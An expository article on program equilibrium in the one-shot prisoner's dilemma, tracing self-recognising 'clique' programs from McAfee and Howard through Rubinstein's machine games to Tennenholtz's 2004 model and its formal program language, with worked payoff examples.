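# Program equilibrium: Tennenholtz's 2004 model and the program that cooperates only with its own copy

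## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma in standard game theory

When two self-interested players choose for themselves in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, standard game theory allows only one stable outcome, in which both defect. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz proved that both can cooperate, with neither able to gain by switching, if each player submits a computer program and the programs can read each other before choosing.

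The game goes back to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent or inform on the other. In the version in Osborne's *Nash Equilibrium* (2004), both get one year if both stay silent and three years if both inform. If only one informs, that one goes free and the other gets four years. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither informs than if both do. In the general form of the game, staying silent is called "cooperate" (C) and informing is called "defect" (D).

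### The game and its payoffs

A game in strategic form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns that player a number for every combination of actions. Tennenholtz, like many game theorists, calls the actions "strategies". "Action" is a clearer word for C and D, because the programs in his model are strategies too.

With two players, Row and Column, a table holds the whole game. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

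| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tennenholtz writes a for the payoff from mutual cooperation, b for cooperating against a defector, c for defecting against a cooperator and d for mutual defection. Here a = 2, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1. Any numbers with c > a > d > b make a prisoner's dilemma, and only that order matters as long as the players pick C or D outright.

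Players can also randomise. A mixed action gives each action a probability, and players judge it by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how likely they are. Suppose Row cooperates with probability p and Column, independently, with probability q. Row's expected payoff is then

2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p.

So Column's cooperation is worth two points to Row, and Row's own cooperation costs Row one point. Row controls only p.

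A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available against the other's choice. If Column plays C, Row gets 2 from C and 3 from D. If Column plays D, Row gets 0 from C and 1 from D. D is therefore Row's best reply to either action. It is also Row's best reply to any mixture of the two, because the expression above always falls as p rises.

### Howard's three arguments for defecting

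J. V. Howard uses the same four payoffs in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and gives three arguments for playing D. The arguments differ a good deal in how much they assume.

One argument is that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of actions in which neither player can gain by changing their own action alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to D. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by switching to D. If both defect, a player who switches to C drops from 1 to 0. Mixed strategies add no further equilibria, because any positive probability of cooperating lowers the player's expected payoff. John Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the definition and observed that no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy, meaning one that some other strategy beats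 whatever the opponents do. One of his small examples has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 1 each for the cooperative pair of actions and −1 each at the equilibrium, though he did not dwell on it.

Equilibrium alone is a fairly weak reason to act, because an equilibrium action is best given what the other player will do, and the player still has to be right about that. Osborne bases this belief on experience, assuming that players have met many opponents drawn from the same population and know how they typically behave.

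Howard's maximin argument requires no such belief. A maximin choice is the one with the best worst-case result. D guarantees at least 1 and C might yield 0, so a cautious player defects. However, an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, in discussing a related game called the stag hunt, that maximin suits zero-sum games, in which a rational opponent is trying to hold down one's score. Planning for the worst case is harder to justify when both players can do well together.

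Howard thinks the most powerful argument for D is dominance. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and D gives Row one point more than C in both columns of the table. Row only needs to know its own payoffs to see this, and doesn't have to predict what Column will do, judge whether Column is rational, or know Column's payoffs.

The argument assumes that Column's choice stays fixed while Row compares C with D. In 1966 Anatol Rapoport proposed a way around this assumption, which Howard restates. If both players are perfectly rational and identically placed, they must reach the same answer, as two good students do when given the same sum. Row is then choosing between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In the notation above, q equals p, so the expected payoff becomes 1 + p, and full cooperation is best. Howard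 calls this argument unusual, understandably, since nothing in the strategic form links the two choices. A standard game theorist will reply that Row still gains a point by defecting, whatever Column has chosen.

### Why "I will cooperate if you will" is not an available action

The natural response is to make cooperation conditional. Row gains twice as much from Column's cooperation as it loses by cooperating, so Row benefits from raising p only if q rises by more than half as much. A player who could choose "C if you play C, otherwise D" would create that link between p and q.

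In the one-shot game, no player can choose an instruction that depends on the other player's choice. The only actions are C and D, and the players move simultaneously. By this Osborne means that no player, when choosing, is informed of the action any other player has chosen, though they may act at different times. Osborne does allow an action to include contingencies, such as an instruction to buy shares if a stock falls below ten dollars, but the stock price is a fact about the outside world that the player can look up when the time comes. Row cannot look up Column's choice, so the conditional instruction never yields C or D.

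Another difficulty arises when each player follows a rule that depends on the other's action. If Row adopts "do the same as Column" and Column adopts "do the opposite of Row", no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both adopt "do the same as the other", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which one occurs.

Letting the players move in turn removes the circularity but leaves the dilemma. David Hume described the case in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help with the harvest, but whoever receives help first has no reason to return it. With the payoffs above, the second player sees the first player's action and has four possible plans: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, or do the opposite. If the first player has cooperated, the second gets 3 by defecting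 and 2 by cooperating. If the first has defected, the second gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The first player therefore expects defection either way, and defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the only equilibrium here pairs defection with the plan "always defect". If the second player could be bound to the plan "imitate", the first would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and would cooperate, but the game gives the second player no way to be bound.

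In 1971 the theorist Nigel Howard (a different Howard) studied such conditional rules systematically by arranging them in levels. At the first level, both players choose C or D. At the second, Column chooses a rule for replying to Row's action. At the third, Row chooses a rule for replying to Column's rule, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Column imitates Row's action, and Row cooperates with an imitator and defects against anyone else. Column gets 2 by imitating, but would get 1 by always defecting and 0 with either of the other two rules. Against an imitator, Row gets 2 by cooperating and would get 1 by defecting.

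The construction is consistent, but it is hard to say what it recommends to actual players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how they would agree on a level or on which of them imitates the other, and why either should expect the other to carry out an announced intention when ignoring it would be better for them. The last question seems to me the decisive one, because if a player can drop a rule at the moment of action, announcing it only predicts what the player will do. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as, among other things, a rigorous way to implement conditional moves of this kind.

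### Routes to cooperation known before 2004

Game theorists already had several ways to get cooperation out of these payoffs. Each of them adds something to the one-shot game.

**Indefinite repetition.** Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another round. Both players follow a strategy known as grim: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. Nash made this point about grim in written comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Repetition adds later rounds in which to punish defection and a record of what the other player did. The number of rounds has to be open-ended, because both players would defect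 in a known last round whatever had happened before. Defection in the previous round would then go unpunished, so both would defect there too, and so on back to the start. Even open-ended repetition does not guarantee cooperation. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium, and the folk theorems show that equilibria exist with mutual cooperation in any fraction of the rounds.

Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that players can cooperate in games with a known last round if the complexity of their strategies is limited. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman measures a strategy's complexity by the size of the smallest automaton that can carry it out. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and its next state depends on the current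 one and the other player's action.

A small example shows why a cap on states helps. In a hundred-round game, two players who both use grim, which needs only two states, each score 200. The only profitable departure is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the hundredth, for a total of 201; defecting first in round 99 only ties, and defecting earlier loses. But an automaton needs a hundred states to count to the hundredth round against an opponent who always cooperates. If the cap is lower, neither player can make this departure, so cooperation throughout is an equilibrium. Neyman's theorems go well beyond this case and allow very large caps. The players are still strict payoff maximisers. The approach adds both repetition and a cap on complexity to the one-shot game. The cap alone would not produce cooperation, since a one-state machine can defect in a single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia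 of Philosophy calls it a little unfortunate that cooperation should come from a deficiency in the players rather than from some extra capacity.

**Contracts and mediators.** Nash's theory of non-cooperative games assumes that each participant acts without collaboration or communication. He distinguished these games from cooperative ones, in which players may communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. A contract adds this kind of outside enforcement. If both players sign an agreement that fines a defector 1.5 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector yields −0.5 instead of 1. Cooperation now dominates, as it would with any fine above one point. The contract changes the payoffs, so the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and it requires somebody outside the game to observe what they did and collect the fine.

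Game theorists have also studied mediators with no power to enforce, which take messages from the players and privately recommend an action to each. The players remain free to ignore the recommendations. Tennenholtz cites Françoise Forges's 1986 work on the resulting "communication equilibria" as related to his own idea. Such mediators make new outcomes possible in some games, but not in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a player advised to cooperate still gains a point by defecting, whatever the mediator has told the other. Neyman notes that even when the game is repeated for any fixed number of rounds, every communication equilibrium consists of repeated mutual defection.

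## Programs that recognise their own text, 1984 to 1998

A player can announce a conditional rule and then break it, but a program acting for the player follows the rule written into it, and an opponent who can read its text can check that rule beforehand. In the 1980s R. Preston McAfee, at the University of Western Ontario, and J. V. Howard, at the London School of Economics, independently used this idea to get cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

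McAfee and Howard arrived at the same program, which cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. McAfee's paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984), remained unpublished. Howard learned of it just before his own article was printed, and added a note saying that McAfee had established the result and its application to the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits both with the first demonstrations. Howard called the program MIRROR. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within the clique of its own copies. They note that in both the 1984 and 1988 versions the program always returns an answer, cooperates with itself and never cooperates when its opponent defects.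 "Clique program" is a convenient general name for it.

### Howard's tournament of masked players

The idea of letting players inspect each other came from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a program's entire text, so anyone who has the number can recover the program. Binmore did not reach Howard's conclusion; Barasz and colleagues note that he rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

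Howard combined Binmore's suggestion with the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod had described in 1980. Axelrod's entrants were programs that played the prisoner's dilemma against each other about 200 times, and they could identify an opponent and remember its earlier moves. The most successful was Rapoport's TIT-FOR-TAT, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Howard wanted a similar tournament for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

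In his imaginary tournament there are several copies of each program, and every player meets every other player exactly once. The players wear masks, so none can tell which individual it faces, but each receives its opponent's program as data. Two players are of the same type if they have the same program, so players can recognise each other's types. Stored data counts as part of the program, so a player that kept a record of earlier games would change its own type.

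Rapoport's argument for cooperating assumed that the players know each other to be rational, but nobody had said precisely what that knowledge consists of. Howard instead assumes that the players know each other's algorithms, which is much easier to state.

### The regress of mutual simulation

An obvious way to use the opponent's program is to run it. Program A feeds its own text to program B, waits for B's action, and then chooses. This works if B is a constant program, one that plays the same action whatever the opponent submits. But if B uses the same method as A, then A simulates B, the simulated B simulates A, and so on. No simulation ever finishes, so neither program chooses an action.

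Howard therefore requires every program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) handles the same loop by giving each player a default action, used if the program never stops or its output is not an available action. He admits that this is arbitrary and notes that the standard model of a game specifies no default.

Rules of this kind guarantee an outcome but do not guarantee cooperation. Suppose two programs each simulate the other for up to N steps, copy its action if they find it in time, and defect if they don't. Simulating N steps takes at least N steps, and each program still has to act on the result. Neither can finish within the other's limit, so both defect.

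Simulation helps when one side has more computing power. Howard imagines "superior" programs on fast computers that always have time to work out what an "inferior" program on a slow computer will do, and then play the same action. He calls this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT. An inferior program playing against it gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Its position is like that of the chooser in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the chooser's decision. If the programmer of an inferior program has a listing of the superior one, it is sensible to make the inferior program cooperate with that program and with exact copies of itself, and defect against all others.

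In a population with two copies of a superior program that also recognises its own type, and two copies each of two inferior programs built this way, every player has five games. A superior player gets 2 from each game, for a total of 10. An inferior player gets 2 against its own copy, 2 against each superior player and 1 against each inferior player of the other type, for a total of 8. The superior programs do best, as Howard says they will, but their advantage lasts only until someone enters a faster program. If the rules require only that programs stop eventually, then for any program there is another that can forecast its moves, so no program is superior to all the rest.

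The philosopher Peter Danielson also treated conditional cooperators as programs that can read and execute one another. One of his designs approximates the rule "cooperate if the opponent would cooperate in return, otherwise defect". A second also requires that the opponent would defect if it did not receive cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both cooperate with their own copies, and the second also exploits unconditional cooperators, getting a payoff of 3 rather than 2. According to the same entry, his programs can still fall into endless loops with some opponents. Text comparison avoids this problem because it never runs the opponent's program.

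### Why MIRROR outscores a constant defector

After describing the regress, Howard observes that simulation looks unnecessary anyway, because D is dominant and a program might as well play it without reading anything. He then enters five copies of a program that always plays D in the tournament, alongside five copies of MIRROR.

Each player plays nine games. A MIRROR player plays four against copies of itself, in which both cooperate, and five against defectors, in which both defect, so it scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13. A defector plays four against other defectors and five against MIRROR players. Both players defect in all nine, so it scores 4 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 9.

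A MIRROR player's lead over a defector depends only on the number of MIRROR players. With m of them and n defectors, a MIRROR player scores 2(m − 1) + n and a defector scores (n − 1) + m, so the MIRROR player is ahead by m − 1. A single MIRROR player has nobody to cooperate with and ties with the defectors, but two or more MIRROR players always outscore them.

One of Axelrod's entrants, J. Graaskamp, had already written a program that tried to recognise its twin from the other program's first 56 moves. Another program could make the same 56 moves and then behave differently. The "green-beard effect" in biology has the same weakness. A gene gives its carriers a visible label and also makes them behave altruistically towards others with that label, so a mutant that has the label without the altruism can exploit them. In Howard's model the label is the gene itself. A program that matches MIRROR's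 text has MIRROR's instructions, so it will also cooperate with MIRROR. Howard doubts that any organism recognises sections of genetic code directly.

### How a program can check for its own text

MIRROR has to compare the opponent's text with its own, but the tournament gives it only the opponent's. It cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself. Rubinstein points out that the full program is always longer than any text written inside it, because it also includes the instructions that do the comparing.

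A modeller can avoid the difficulty by giving each program its own text as well as its opponent's, and Oesterheld notes that the results are the same either way. Rubinstein thought it less natural to assume that players have a description of themselves. The assumption is unnecessary, because a program can reconstruct its own text from a part of it. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine.

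Howard first gives the method as an algorithm in English. Its text has two halves. Call the opening half A. It consists of ordinary instructions, and the second half is A again, inside quotation marks. The whole algorithm therefore has the form

A "A".

Following the instructions in A, the reader checks whether a proposed algorithm consists of the text quoted at the end of the instructions, followed by that same text in quotation marks. If it does, the reader declares the proposed algorithm the same as A, and otherwise declares it different.

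A candidate that passes consists of A followed by A in quotation marks, and nothing else, so it matches the algorithm letter for letter. The algorithm stores A only once but uses it as the pattern for both the instructions and the quotation. It avoids an endless series of nested quotations because A refers to the quoted text by its position instead of containing it.

Rubinstein gives an even shorter version, which consists of a text, the word "is", and the same text again. The text contains "is" twice, so the third "is" marks the middle. The program plays C if the input on both sides of the third "is" matches the stored text, and D otherwise.

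The program in Howard's appendix implements the same idea in 37 numbered lines, written in a dialect of the programming language BASIC. Lines 10 to 180 are the working code. Lines 190 to 360 each consist of the word DATA followed by a copy of one line of the code, without its number. Line 370 is END. A DATA line only stores a string. The command READ fetches the stored strings in order, and RESTORE goes back to the first.

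The program reads its opponent one line at a time. For each line, it fetches a stored string, uses it to build the line it expects, and compares that with the opponent's line. It goes through the stored strings twice.

| Stage | Opponent's lines | Expected content |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 10 to 180 | line number, then the stored string |
| Second pass | 190 to 360 | line number, the word DATA, then the same stored string |
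| Final check | 370 | the line number and END |

The fifth stored string, for example, is RESTORE. On the first pass, the program uses it to check that the opponent's line 50 is "50 RESTORE". Each pass ends at the last stored string, "STOP". The program then returns to the first string but keeps counting line numbers from 180, so it expects line 190 next. When it reaches RESTORE again, it checks that line 230 is "230 DATA RESTORE". Eighteen stored strings are thus enough to check 36 lines, and the program builds the last line separately.

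The program prints "Different Program" and stops at the first mismatch. If all 37 lines match, it prints "Same Program". To turn it into MIRROR, a programmer would replace those messages with D and C, and change the corresponding DATA lines. The comparison is literal, and Howard remarks that adding a few spaces to one line and its stored copy produces a program that recognises its own copies but not the original.

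### The recursion theorem

These constructions are instances of a general result, Kleene's second recursion theorem. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, a paper dated December 1999, uses it to define MIRROR exactly. He numbers all programs, so that every program has an index from which one can recover its text, and writes φₑ for the function that program e computes. The theorem concerns any computable function f of two numbers. It states that some program e satisfies

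φₑ(x) ≃ f(e, x) for every input x.

The symbol ≃ means that either the two sides are equal or neither has a value because the computation never ends. In plain terms, a programmer can write instructions that use the program's own index as if it were already available, and some program will carry them out.

Howard's algorithm suggests why this is true. Let A be instructions to take the text quoted at the end, write that text followed by the same text in quotation marks, work out the index of the result, and compute f from that index and the input. The program A "A" assembles its own complete text and finds its own index.

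For the prisoner's dilemma, let f(e, x) be C if x = e and D otherwise. Comparing two numbers is certainly computable, so the theorem provides a program e with

φₑ(x) = C if x = e, and φₑ(x) = D if x ≠ e.

Nakayama calls a program with this property a self-recognising player. The definition requires an answer for every input, so such a program always halts, whatever its opponent would do. The theorem also gives infinitely many solutions e, so there are infinitely many self-recognising players, each of which defects against all the others.

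The theorem works equally well if C and D are swapped in the definition. The resulting program defects against its own copies and cooperates with all other programs, and Nakayama mentions it as an example of a highly irrational player. The theorem also gives a simulating program its own text, which the program must feed to its opponent. Rubinstein describes a machine that goes through a list of all machines until it recognises itself, and then runs its opponent on the description it has found. Against another machine of the same kind, it still loops forever. The clique program also relies on self-reference, but it avoids the loop by comparing texts instead of running them.

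### Are two copies one player?

Howard considers an objection to the whole approach. If two players have the same program, they may effectively be the same individual, in which case no real prisoner's dilemma takes place between them.

Howard first replies that the programs need not be entirely identical. A more sophisticated program could look for the subroutine, a self-contained block of code, that its opponent uses to play a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperate if it is identical to its own. The two programs could differ in everything else, and could even keep different records of past games, as long as they did not consult those records when playing the dilemma. Howard compares them to twins, who share genes but are still separate people.

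For this reply to work, the inspecting program has to establish that the opponent uses the right subroutine and doesn't merely contain it, since other code might ignore the subroutine's output and defect. This is harder than comparing two complete texts. Howard describes such programs but does not write one.

He also separates his result from cooperation between relatives. In his account of kinship, relatives share genes, and a shared gene benefits from both players' payoffs, so the two are added together. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each player, cooperation by only one is worth 3 to each, and mutual defection is worth 2 to each. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so the game is no longer a dilemma. MIRROR players keep the original payoffs and still face the dilemma.

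A better answer to the objection is a pair of different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but each defect against a copy of themselves. Their cooperation cannot depend on the players' being one individual. Howard calls this a model of symbiosis and says that a simple change to his algorithm would produce it. One way would be to give the two programs the same text except for their opening lines. Each would then check that its opponent has the other opening line and matches in everything else. Rubinstein sets the construction of such a pair as an exercise.

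### From a stable population to a game between machines

Howard concludes that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a solution in the same sense that TIT-FOR-TAT solves the repeated one. If every player uses MIRROR, every game ends in mutual cooperation, and no small group of invading programs can exploit the population. He borrows this notion of stability from evolutionary biology, where a strategy is stable if any small group of invaders does worse than the majority and dies out.

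Invaders that always defect still fall behind by m − 1 points, but invaders that use a clique program with a different text must be a small group, because they also cooperate among themselves. If there are k of them, each scores 2(k − 1) + m, while a MIRROR player scores 2(m − 1) + k, so MIRROR leads by m − k. With 90 MIRROR players and 10 invaders, the scores are 188 and 108. With 10 MIRROR players and 90 invaders, the scores would be reversed and MIRROR would die out. Any clique program is stable once it has a large enough majority, and Howard's argument includes no reason why one text should prevail over another.

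He also notes that how well a program does depends on the programs it meets, and that there may be no single program that is best in every population. His result concerns one population playing one game, and he does not define a game in which the players choose programs or say in general when a pair of programs is in equilibrium.

Rubinstein comes much closer to a general model in section 10.4 of his book, where he credits Howard for the self-recognising machine and refers readers to McAfee. His players are Turing machines, mathematical models of computers that follow a finite list of instructions to read and write symbols on an endless tape. He explains why a player's type must be an algorithm and cannot be just any rule that assigns an action to every opposing type. With n types and two actions there are 2ⁿ such rules, which is always more than n, so there cannot be a type for every rule.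 The argument also holds for infinite sets. Algorithms have finite texts, so each can take any other, or itself, as input. Nigel Howard had needed a hierarchy of levels to keep conditional rules consistent, but here all the programs can be on the same level.

For any two-player game, Rubinstein then defines a "machine game". Each player chooses a machine, each machine receives a description of the other, and the machines' outputs are the actions in the original game. Rationality can now apply either to the actions or to the choice of machine. A player whose machine always makes the best reply to the opponent's action can use the constant defector, and two such players get 1 each. If the players instead choose rationally among machines, a pair of self-recognising machines is an equilibrium and each player gets 2, even though D is still the dominant action in the original game.

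Rubinstein compares three reasons a player might give for cooperating. The first, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", is not an algorithm. The second, "I play C because otherwise my opponent will play D", requires each player to know intentions that depend on the player's own action. The third is to cooperate if and only if the opponent is "like me". He finds nothing illogical in this, since a machine can check it.

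Rubinstein adds that the result extends to other games, where any "enforceable" outcome can arise in an equilibrium of the machine game. An outcome is enforceable if each player has an action that prevents the other from getting more than that outcome gives them, whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting limits the other player to at most 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both enforceable. The outcome in which one player cooperates and the other defects is not enforceable, because the cooperator gets 0 and could always secure 1 by defecting. Rubinstein covers this in less than two pages and leaves the general proof to the reader.

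## Tennenholtz's 2004 model: players submit programs

Tennenholtz came to the idea from electronic commerce. Researchers were already adapting economic theory to the Internet, for example by working out how the structure of a communication network affects an online auction. Tennenholtz thought this work made little use of the fact that programs, rather than people, would carry out the protocols. The version of his paper on his university website cites none of the three earlier treatments by McAfee, J. V. Howard and Rubinstein.

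Tennenholtz was interested in software agents, programs that act on behalf of a user. The most famous at the time were eBay's simple proxies, which bid for users according to their instructions. When agents working for different users run on the same computer, each can refer to the others, and he wanted to know how this affects ordinary game-theoretic reasoning.

His example involves two programmers who each have private disk space and must decide whether to open it to public use. Each does best if only the other shares and worst if they alone share. Both prefer mutual sharing to no sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with "allow" as C and "do not allow" as D. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software as Tennenholtz's motivating example, but his own examples are the bidding proxies and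 the disk space.

Each programmer submits a program that tells the computer which action to take. The simplest programs just name an action, but a program may also read the other program before choosing one.

### Programs as instructions and as files

Tennenholtz credits this possibility to John von Neumann, whose *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) described the design of an early electronic computer. As Tennenholtz reads it, the report explains that a program is both a set of instructions for the computer to carry out and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare.

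This is a modern reading of the report. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, point out that von Neumann preferred the words "code" and "orders", and that he proposed keeping code and data in one memory mainly to simplify the machine. His design also limited how a program could change its own instructions. One of the 32 bits in each unit of memory showed whether it held an instruction or data, and a program that wrote over an instruction could change only the memory address in it. Haigh and colleagues found no use of the phrase "stored program" before 1949, when a team at IBM adopted it.

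The historical correction does not affect the model, which requires only the ability to read and compare programs, and any modern computer can do that.

### From the base game to the program game

The model begins with a game in strategic form, the base game, with finitely many players and actions. Like Rubinstein, Tennenholtz then defines a second game, the program game, in which the players choose programs instead of actions. Each program is a strategy in the program game, so he has to specify exactly which programs are available. Otherwise the claim that no other program does better has no definite meaning.

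Tennenholtz writes PROGᵢ(G) for the set of programs player i can choose when the base game is G, and PROG(G) for the set of program profiles, each containing one program per player. These sets depend on G because a program must be able to refer to every player and assign a probability to every action.

The players choose their programs simultaneously, so no player sees another's program before submitting. The computer then runs the programs, which can read one another's text. Each program outputs an action of the base game, which may be mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the output is a pair (x, y), where x is the probability of C and y is the probability of D.

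A profile of programs therefore produces a probability distribution over the outcomes of the base game. Suppose Row's program outputs (1/2, 1/2) and Column's outputs (1/4, 3/4). The two random draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

| Row's action | Column's action | Probability | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 1/8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | D | 3/8 | 0 | 3 |
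| D | C | 1/8 | 3 | 0 |
| D | D | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |

Row's expected payoff is 1 and Column's is 1.75. Tennenholtz writes Uᵢ(p) for the expected payoff of player i when the players submit the profile p = (p₁, …, pₙ).

He can now define his central concept. A profile p is a program equilibrium if, for every player i, there is no other program p′ in PROGᵢ(G) with

Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁, p′, pᵢ₊₁, …, pₙ) > Uᵢ(p).

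In a program equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by switching programs while the others keep theirs. This is Nash's definition applied to the program game. The inequality is strict, so a profile can still be an equilibrium when some other program would do equally well.

Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, because Column's program defects whatever Row submits. Two programs that always cooperate are not, because Row could gain a point by submitting a program that always defects.

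Each player in this model picks one program, and any randomness comes from inside that program. Tennenholtz leaves random choice among programs for later study. Duclaux and colleagues allow it, and define a mixed program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which players may choose their programs at random.

### The language in the appendix

Tennenholtz specifies the available programs with a formal grammar, a set of rules for building texts. It begins with the placeholder "program" and replaces placeholders step by step until only actual symbols remain. One rule, for example, turns "program" into

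IF *condition* THEN *program* ELSE *program*.

Further rules can turn the condition into P1 = P2 and the two remaining programs into DO(1, 0) and DO(0, 1), which gives a clique program. A text is a program in this language only if some sequence of rules can produce it.

There are only a few commands:

- DO selects an action. DO(1, 0) cooperates, DO(0, 1) defects, and DO(1/2, 1/2) gives each action an even chance. The program halts once it has carried out a DO.
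- An assignment such as X(1, 2) := (0, 1) stores an action in a variable, so that DO(X(1, 2)) can call for it later.
- IF, THEN and ELSE choose between two continuations, either of which may be empty.
- STOP ends the program. It is there only for clarity, because DO already does so.

Semicolons mark the end of a command, and braces group commands together.

A condition states that two terms are equal or unequal. The terms can be texts, player numbers, actions or variables. P1 to Pn stand for the texts of the programs submitted by players 1 to n. MY PROGRAM stands for the text of the program in which it occurs, and MY INDEX for the number of the player who submitted that program. Because MY PROGRAM is built into the language, programs don't need the self-reproducing constructions that Howard and Rubinstein used.

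The grammar allows only whole numbers inside a variable's brackets, but one program in the main text uses MY INDEX there. This slip is harmless because a program can get the same effect by testing MY INDEX first.

### Two programs, step by step

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma takes three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0);
ELSE DO(0, 1);
STOP;
```

Let Row be player 1 and Column player 2, and suppose both submit this text. The computer runs Row's program, compares the two files, finds them identical and reaches DO(1, 0). It does the same for Column's program. Both players cooperate, and each gets 2.

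Suppose Column instead submits `DO(0, 1);`. Row's program compares the files, finds a difference and goes to the ELSE branch, so it defects. Column's program also defects, without making any comparison. If Column had submitted `DO(1, 0);`, Row's program would have run the same way, and Row would have defected against a cooperator and received 3.

The second program is made up for illustration and uses a variable and MY INDEX:

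```
X(1, 1) := (3/4, 1/4);
IF P1 ≠ P2 THEN {DO(0, 1); STOP;} ELSE;
IF MY INDEX = 1 THEN DO(1, 0);
ELSE DO(X(1, 1));
STOP;
```

Suppose again that both players submit the same text. Row's program first stores the action (3/4, 1/4). The files are identical, so it follows the empty ELSE and continues to the third line, where MY INDEX is 1 and it cooperates. Column's program runs the same way until the third line, where MY INDEX is 2, so it fetches the stored action and cooperates with probability 3/4. Row's expected payoff is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, and Column's is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 2.25.

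So two identical programs can act differently, because the computer runs each for a different player. Tennenholtz needs this for games in which the players have different roles. If only one player submits this second program, the two programs differ, and it defects on the second line, whichever player submitted it.

### What a two-player program can detect

These examples suggest that a program in this language can learn little about its opponent, and the grammar shows exactly how much it can learn.

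In any valid program that serves player 1, a test of MY INDEX always has the same result, because the index is 1. P1 and MY PROGRAM refer to the same text, so they are always equal when compared. The numbers and actions written into the program are fixed, and a variable can hold only an action that the program itself has assigned to it. The grammar also permits comparisons such as P2 = (0, 1), but this test always fails because no valid program consists of a bare pair of numbers.

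The only informative test compares P2 with the program's own text. The result is "different" for every opponent that is not an exact copy, so the program takes the same branches against all of them and reaches the same DO. Against an exact copy, it may take other branches and reach a different DO.

For a given player, then, any two-player program amounts to two instructions. One gives the action against an identical text, and the other gives the action against any other text. If the program does not randomise, there are four possibilities:

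| Against an identical text | Against any other text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | DO(1, 0); |
| C | D | IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1); |
| D | C | IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(0, 1); ELSE DO(1, 0); |
| D | D | DO(0, 1); |

The first and last rows are the constant programs, the second is the clique program, and the third is the program that Nakayama called highly irrational. Mixed actions add more possibilities but don't change the structure. A program that tests MY INDEX has one such pair of instructions for each player, or four instructions in all.

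Each row of the table covers infinitely many texts, since a programmer can always add an unused assignment. When two players submit different texts, each program runs its second instruction regardless of what the other does. A clique program therefore defects against a constant cooperator, a constant defector, and a variant of itself. With more than two players, a program can also check whether two of the others submitted matching texts, but not what those texts would do.

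A program in this language cannot use its opponent's program in most of the ways that came up in the 1980s and 1990s. It cannot run its opponent, because DO applies only to an action or to a variable containing one. The programs studied in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) run their opponents, so none of them could be written in this language. A program also cannot search its opponent for a particular subroutine, because it can only compare whole files.

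The language also has no text constants, so a program cannot check for a specific text other than its own. This rules out Howard's symbiotic pair, in which two different programs recognise each other and defect against their own copies. Two different wordings of the program in the third row of the table would cooperate with each other and defect against their own copies, as Howard wanted, but they would also cooperate with every constant defector.

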